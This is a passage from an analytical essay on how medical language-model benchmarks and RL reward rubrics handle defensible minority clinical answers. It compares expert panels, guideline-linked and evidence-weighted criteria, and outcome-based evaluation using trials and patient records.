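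Wu and colleagues report that the three ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the options rated appropriate or inappropriate. This is weak evidence of agreement on the uncertain options, where most minority answers would be. Three raters is also a small number, and most of the specialists worked in academic medical centers. NOHARM is also a test, not a training reward. If its scores were used as rewards in GRPO, a mild error could still affect training as much as a severe one when the answers in a group differed in nothing else, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

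Asking panelists which answers they would accept, rather than which is best, can also change which answer scores highest. For example, a hypothetical panel of 10 American and 10 Canadian doctors might judge answers to the 43-year-old woman's question about mammograms. When asked for the single best answer, 9 choose "start now", 9 choose "wait" and 2 choose the open answer that explains the disagreement. The open answer scores 2/9, or 0.22. When asked which answers they would accept, 18 accept the open answer and 12 accept each of the others, so the open answer scores 1.0 and the others score 0.67.

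For training, it is probably best to have a panel decide which answers are acceptable and then give all of them full credit. If most of the cardiologists would accept either course for the 62-year-old man, the author lists both, and training favors neither. The cutoff is arbitrary, but it does less damage than a small difference in credit that training magnifies.

The main obstacle is the number of ratings required. NOHARM needed 12,747 for 100 cases, or about 127 per case. At that rate, HealthBench's 5,000 conversations would need roughly 640,000. A developer could reduce that number by sending the panel only the criteria that name a treatment, a dose or a threshold.

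A panel would still fail a doctor with a good argument but few supporters, such as the allergist in late 2008 or the physicians who tried ivacaftor. Of these repairs, only a criterion that accepts reasons can reward such an answer without also rewarding silence or a false claim, but it is also the one graders are most likely to get wrong.

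## Tying criteria to dated evidence or to patient outcomes

Two other proposals would make rewards depend less on expert opinion, but they differ on what should replace it. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) want to tie rewards more closely to guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train and test models less on guidelines and more on what happened to patients after treatment.

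Mutisya and colleagues object that HealthBench relies on physicians' opinions, which may turn one region's habits or one doctor's quirks into a standard for everyone. They would link each criterion to a specific edition of a guideline and weight it by the GRADE rating of its evidence. Rules about context could override a criterion that doesn't suit the patient or the setting. They would later add data on patients' outcomes to the rewards, so the two proposals overlap, but in theirs outcomes only supplement the guidelines.

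This was a roadmap, and other teams have since built parts of it. Some overrides would be simple. For the Brazilian chest pain case, Hisada and colleagues collected 54 answers from 18 models. None met the 9-point criterion that required a Brazilian emergency number, but 48 met the Japanese version. A rule that substituted the local number would fix this without any medical dispute.

### A source for every medical claim

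*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese benchmark with 1,536 items and 6,411 criteria. Each criterion that makes a medical claim has a record of the source document, its version and the passage that supports the claim, with separate fields for the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation. The sources are about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, textbooks and similar documents. An AI agent checked whether each passage supported its criterion and applied to the patient in the case, and physicians reviewed its findings.

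Two of the drafting rules would help a defensible minority answer. A criterion's wording must match the certainty of the evidence, so "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" are different requirements. An item can't score the same medical claim twice, a rule that would have prevented the double penalty in the beta-blocker rubric.

However, the scoring could be harsher, because an answer gets no points for an item if it makes any of the safety-critical errors listed for that item. These errors can include recommendations that conflict with key evidence, so an author could list a defensible departure as one, and an answer containing it would then score zero on the item.

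The benchmark has three levels, and Zhao and colleagues tested ten models on each.

| Level | Items | What the model receives | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a guideline | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardized scenarios | 852 | A clear question with all the necessary facts | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | A full laboratory report, with no problem stated | 0.182–0.447 |

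The models recalled the guidelines almost perfectly but applied them much less well. On the laboratory reports, they earned an average of 77% of the points for identifying relevant information but only about 16% of those for matching it to evidence or recommending next steps. The score for matching evidence probably understates their ability. To earn those points, an answer had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline or consensus statement, although the models weren't told to name one. An answer that relied on equivalent international guidance might also have received no credit.

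The model grader agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 verdicts (kappa 0.86). In a similar comparison of each physician with the others, average agreement was 92.3% (kappa 0.81). Agreement was weakest on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, with a kappa of 0.70 for the grader and 0.48 to 0.69 for individual physicians. A grader would have to make the same judgment to assess a reasoned departure from a guideline.

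Other developers already reward models for using evidence well. *FaithMed* (2026) describes training that scores each step of a model's reasoning against clinician-designed criteria, and reports that this worked better than rewarding the reasoning as a whole. Such criteria could credit a well-supported departure, but the training also rewards reaching the expected answer. Too much emphasis on evidence may also reduce accuracy. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), raising the weight on faithfulness to evidence from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the faithfulness score from 82.6 to 86.2, but the model hedged more and its accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.1%.

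### Rubrics generated from guidelines

*GAPS* automates more of the work. Its system starts with an American lung cancer guideline, follows its citations back three steps and freezes the resulting collection. For each question, an AI agent defines the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. It then searches the collection, starting with guidelines and moving down to observational studies, and turns what it finds into criteria. The published sample has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, and the model judges agreed with clinical experts 90% of the time (kappa 0.77).

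The system counts a "deviation from best practice" as a fault, such as recommending a second-line treatment when a first-line one is clearly indicated. A critical error, such as recommending a contraindicated drug, reduces the whole score to zero. In 2000, a system like this might have classed feeding peanut to a high-risk baby as a critical error, and the early-peanut answer would then have scored 0 instead of 0.43.

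In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Google researchers (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) built a larger system from BMJ Best Practice, a reference that doctors consult for treatment advice. They used language models to turn 436 of its articles into criteria, decision trees and patient cases. A model grader gives each treatment plan one of four ratings. The top rating goes to a plan that matches the recommendation or makes another clinically appropriate choice, such as an equivalent drug from the same class. The lower ratings depend on how much harm the deviation could cause.

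This is fairer to minority answers than a yes-or-no grade because it penalizes an unusual but safe plan less than a dangerous one. But the grader works from criteria taken from the BMJ article, so it will probably recognize an equivalent drug more easily than a good reason to prescribe no drug. It gave the same rating as physicians to 178 of 200 plans, but the physicians found a major deviation in only one of them. Bergamaschi and colleagues call strict adherence "an imperfect proxy for clinical quality".

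### Weighting a strong recommendation with weak evidence

Weighting criteria by evidence matters most for the many strong recommendations that rest on weak evidence. Suppose a panel strongly recommends a treatment on very low-certainty evidence, and a rubric gives 8 points for recommending it and 9 for uncontroversial criteria with high-certainty evidence. In an invented scheme, the developer multiplies each weight by 1 for high certainty, 0.75 for moderate, 0.5 for low and 0.25 for very low. The 8 points become 2, and the 9 stay the same. The last column assumes, as before, that the model initially gives the departing answer 30% of the time and that β is 0.2 under the plain objective.

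| Treatment of the criterion | Points | Reward for departing | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by importance alone | 8 | 9/17 = 0.53 | 3.9% |
| Multiply by certainty | 2 | 9/11 = 0.82 | 15% |
| Drop it as too uncertain | 0 | 9/9 = 1.0 | 30% |

Evidence weighting therefore helps the departing answer under the plain objective, but GRPO can cancel the benefit, as it can with any small weight.

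Important advice can also rest on uncertain evidence. Nobody would randomly assign people with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance or wait at home, so the evidence for calling one might get a low rating. Under this scheme, an answer that left out this advice would lose few points. A panel may make a strong recommendation despite weak evidence because the danger is so great.

The scheme also would not help the 62-year-old man after his heart attack, because the American guideline cites level A evidence for his beta-blocker and the criterion would keep its full 8 points. The weights depend on the panel's own rating, which experts may dispute. Kavanagh (2009) argued in *The GRADE System for Rating Clinical Guidelines* that there was no evidence that GRADE itself was reliable.

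Rewording a criterion works better than changing its weight. A rubric could give 4 points for reporting that the guideline recommends the treatment and 4 for explaining how weak the evidence is. An answer that did both and then argued against the treatment would keep all 8 points, so there would be no score difference for GRPO to magnify. Med Evidence Bench could build such criteria from the fields it already stores, though its weights reflect clinical importance and potential harm, not certainty.

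### When a guideline changes after training

Suppose that in 2027 the American guideline makes beta-blockers optional for patients like this man. The developer can use version records to find every criterion that cites the old passage and ask experts to rewrite those criteria. Zhao and colleagues designed their benchmark for this kind of update but have not yet tested the process across successive editions. Language models can help find the changes between editions. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) uses them to pair guidelines with their predecessors and extract the recommendations that differ.

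The man's alternative answer can get full credit on a test the same day the rubric changes. But the trained model is still more likely to give the old answer until the developer retrains it, and retraining may be slow if the alternative has become rare.

The amount of updating could be large. Between December 2025 and September 2026, BMJ revised 283 of the 354 American articles in the Google project, making substantive clinical changes to 140 (about 40% of the 354). Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 630 cases to test models on those changes. Without outside information, seven models followed the new guidance in 71% of cases on average. Web search raised this to about 75%, and supplying the revised article raised it to about 86%. Supplying the old article lowered every model's rate to well below what it was without outside information.

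Giving a model the current guideline is therefore a useful stopgap and much quicker than retraining, although models don't always apply revised guidance fully. Developers could also reward models for using the document they are given instead of memorizing one edition's advice. But a model that follows any document it is given will also follow an outdated one.

Version control helps less with the delay between a new trial and a new guideline. In late 2026, a criterion that requires beta-blockers can cite the current American guideline even though the guideline predates the pooled analysis. *GAPS* excludes later papers to preserve the guideline's original evidence, so a rubric built this way could not reflect the analysis either. A date would still have helped in the peanut case, because a reviewer in 2015 who saw that a criterion relied on a 2008 report could have checked whether anything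 had changed and found LEAP. Developers should therefore review a criterion when a major trial appears, instead of waiting for the guideline's next edition.

### Fewer quirks, more uniform penalties

Linking criteria to guidelines reduces the influence of any one physician's habits. But that influence sometimes helps minority answers get credit, because a physician who disagrees with a guideline may write a rubric that accepts a departure from it.

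Suppose ten physicians write rubrics for similar questions about a treatment that the guideline recommends. Six give 8 of 17 points for recommending it, two give the 8 points for leaving it out, and two don't score the decision. If the model can't tell which rubric will apply, recommending the treatment earns more reward by an average of (6 − 2)/10 × 0.47, or 0.19. With β at 0.2, training reduces the share of answers that leave it out from 30% to about 14%. If all ten physicians give the points for recommending it, the gap is 0.47 and the share falls to 3.9%.

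The quirks also produce errors, so that is not a reason to keep them. Linking would also change less in HealthBench Professional than in this example, because guidelines already support most of its clinical criteria. But automation can apply a uniform penalty to far more of medicine than physicians could cover by hand. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) draws on 32,155 recommendations and pairs each with a conversation in which following it is correct. A model trained on such a set would get few examples in which departing from a recommendation was correct.

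### Predicting the results of completed trials

Kaul and Khurshid think that medical AI should eventually help write guidelines instead of only reading them. They point out that doctors in residency learn about treatment partly by watching what happens to their patients, while language models learn about it from text. Of 789 published evaluations of language models that nominally involved treatment, 702 relied on guidelines or human opinion for the correct answers rather than patient outcomes. Only 16 were reusable treatment benchmarks with real outcomes.

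Better treatment plans don't guarantee better patient outcomes. When Bergamaschi and colleagues showed AI recommendations to nine primary care physicians, the share of the physicians' plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. But the patients were fictional, so the experiment couldn't test whether anyone would have recovered faster. The researchers also cite a randomized trial in which an AI support system in primary care improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days.

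Kaul and Khurshid recommend testing models by asking them to predict the results of completed randomized trials. A developer would describe the patients, treatments, outcome measured and length of follow-up, but withhold the result. The developer would then compare the model's estimate of the effect with what the trial found.

Suppose one model predicts that beta-blockers barely help patients like those in the recent trials, with a hazard ratio of 0.96, and another predicts a hazard ratio of 0.85, a 15% reduction in events. The first estimate is within the confidence intervals of all three large trials. The second is within those of REDUCE-AMI and BETAMI-DANBLOCK but just outside REBOOT's, which starts at 0.89. The first model does slightly better here, although the American rubric would have penalized its advice. But one trial often can't separate two reasonable predictions, so a useful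 test would need many trials.

Benchmarks for predicting trial results already exist, but Kaul and Khurshid argue that they mostly serve drug developers. One counts a trial as a failure if it didn't enroll enough patients, another uses stock prices to infer missing results, and neither shows which treatment is better for a patient.

Trials can also mislead because they are too small, lose participants or enroll unusual patients. Kaul and Khurshid reply that researchers can use such features of a trial's design to predict its result, and so separate the bias from the true effect. This is reasonable across many trials with similar flaws, but harder for a single trial such as ABYSS, where nobody knows how much the open-label design affected hospital admissions.

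A model's training data may also already include the trial results, a problem called leakage. Guidelines summarize trials, and textbooks and websites repeat the guidelines, so withholding one document does not keep its contents out of the training data. Kaul and Khurshid would reduce leakage by training mainly on patient records and keeping randomized trials for testing. That would work well for a model trained only on records, but a general language model has probably been trained on text about every famous trial. The cleanest test would use trials whose results are published after a model's training data ends, though few important trials publish results in any one year. For today's models, the AgeX mammography trial will be one of them.

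### Learning from patient records

Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train on longitudinal records, which follow each patient from treatment to outcome. Researchers can already use one such dataset, CRITICAL, which covers about 400,000 critical care patients before, during and after intensive care.

The main difficulty is confounding. Doctors choose treatments partly by how sick a patient is, so treated and untreated patients differ from the start. For example, if doctors prescribe a drug more often to robust patients than to frail ones, treated patients will tend to die less often even if the drug has no effect on deaths.

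| | Robust patients | Frail patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died with the drug | 240 of 4,800 (5%) | 320 of 1,600 (20%) | 560 of 6,400 (8.8%) |
| Died without it | 60 of 1,200 (5%) | 480 of 2,400 (20%) | 540 of 3,600 (15%) |

A model trained only on the last column would estimate that the drug prevents about 40% of deaths. Analyzing robust and frail patients separately removes the error, but only if the records show who was frail.

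Researchers try to control for such differences with target trial emulation. They describe the randomized trial they would like to run, including who could enter, when follow-up would start and which treatments they would compare. Then they find patients in the records who fit that plan and adjust for the differences they can measure. Kaul and Khurshid don't directly answer the objection about confounding, but their division of the data partly addresses it. If a model learns from records that the useless drug saves lives, a randomized trial of the drug will expose the mistake. For a treatment that no trial has tested, Kaul and Khurshid would compare the model's estimates with estimates from held-out records, which could contain the same bias.

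They also acknowledge that most databases of this kind are not ready for large-scale AI training, and expect any shift to take years. On privacy, they reply that medical models already train on sensitive patient data and that developers can learn how treatments affect groups without exposing individuals.

### Individuals, delays and questions without trials

A trial estimates an average effect, which may not apply to the person asking. Kaul and Khurshid reply that individual patient records from trials can show differences between subgroups and, with stronger assumptions, between individuals. Subgroup analysis helps, as splitting patients by ejection fraction did for beta-blockers. The assumptions about individuals are harder to check because nobody can observe the same person with and without a treatment at the same time. For a woman with a rare gene variant and pancreatitis, there may be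 no subgroup large enough to study. Stopping and restarting her drug could provide better evidence about her, but only after she had already started taking it.

Outcomes also take time to observe. More than eight years passed between LEAP's first enrollment and its results, and a developer would have replaced any model in use at the start long before then. Kaul and Khurshid avoid some of this delay by using existing trials and records. Developers would have to wait for new patients' outcomes to get the feedback that Mutisya and colleagues propose. A developer could reward quicker measures such as blood sugar, but in ACCORD the treatment that lowered blood sugar more also led to more deaths.

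These delays limit how much outcome data would have helped the minority answers in the earlier cases. A reward based on trials could not have favored the allergist who recommended early peanut in late 2008. After LEAP it could have, about two years before the formal American guideline changed. For beta-blockers, the guideline still does not reflect the trial evidence. Trial-based rewards therefore have the greatest advantage over guideline-based ones after a good trial's results are published and before the guideline is updated.

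Other disputes would remain even with perfect data. To reward advice about mammograms for women in their forties, a developer would have to decide how much each benefit and harm counts toward a single score. A model rewarded only for preventing deaths would recommend screening no matter how many biopsies resulted.
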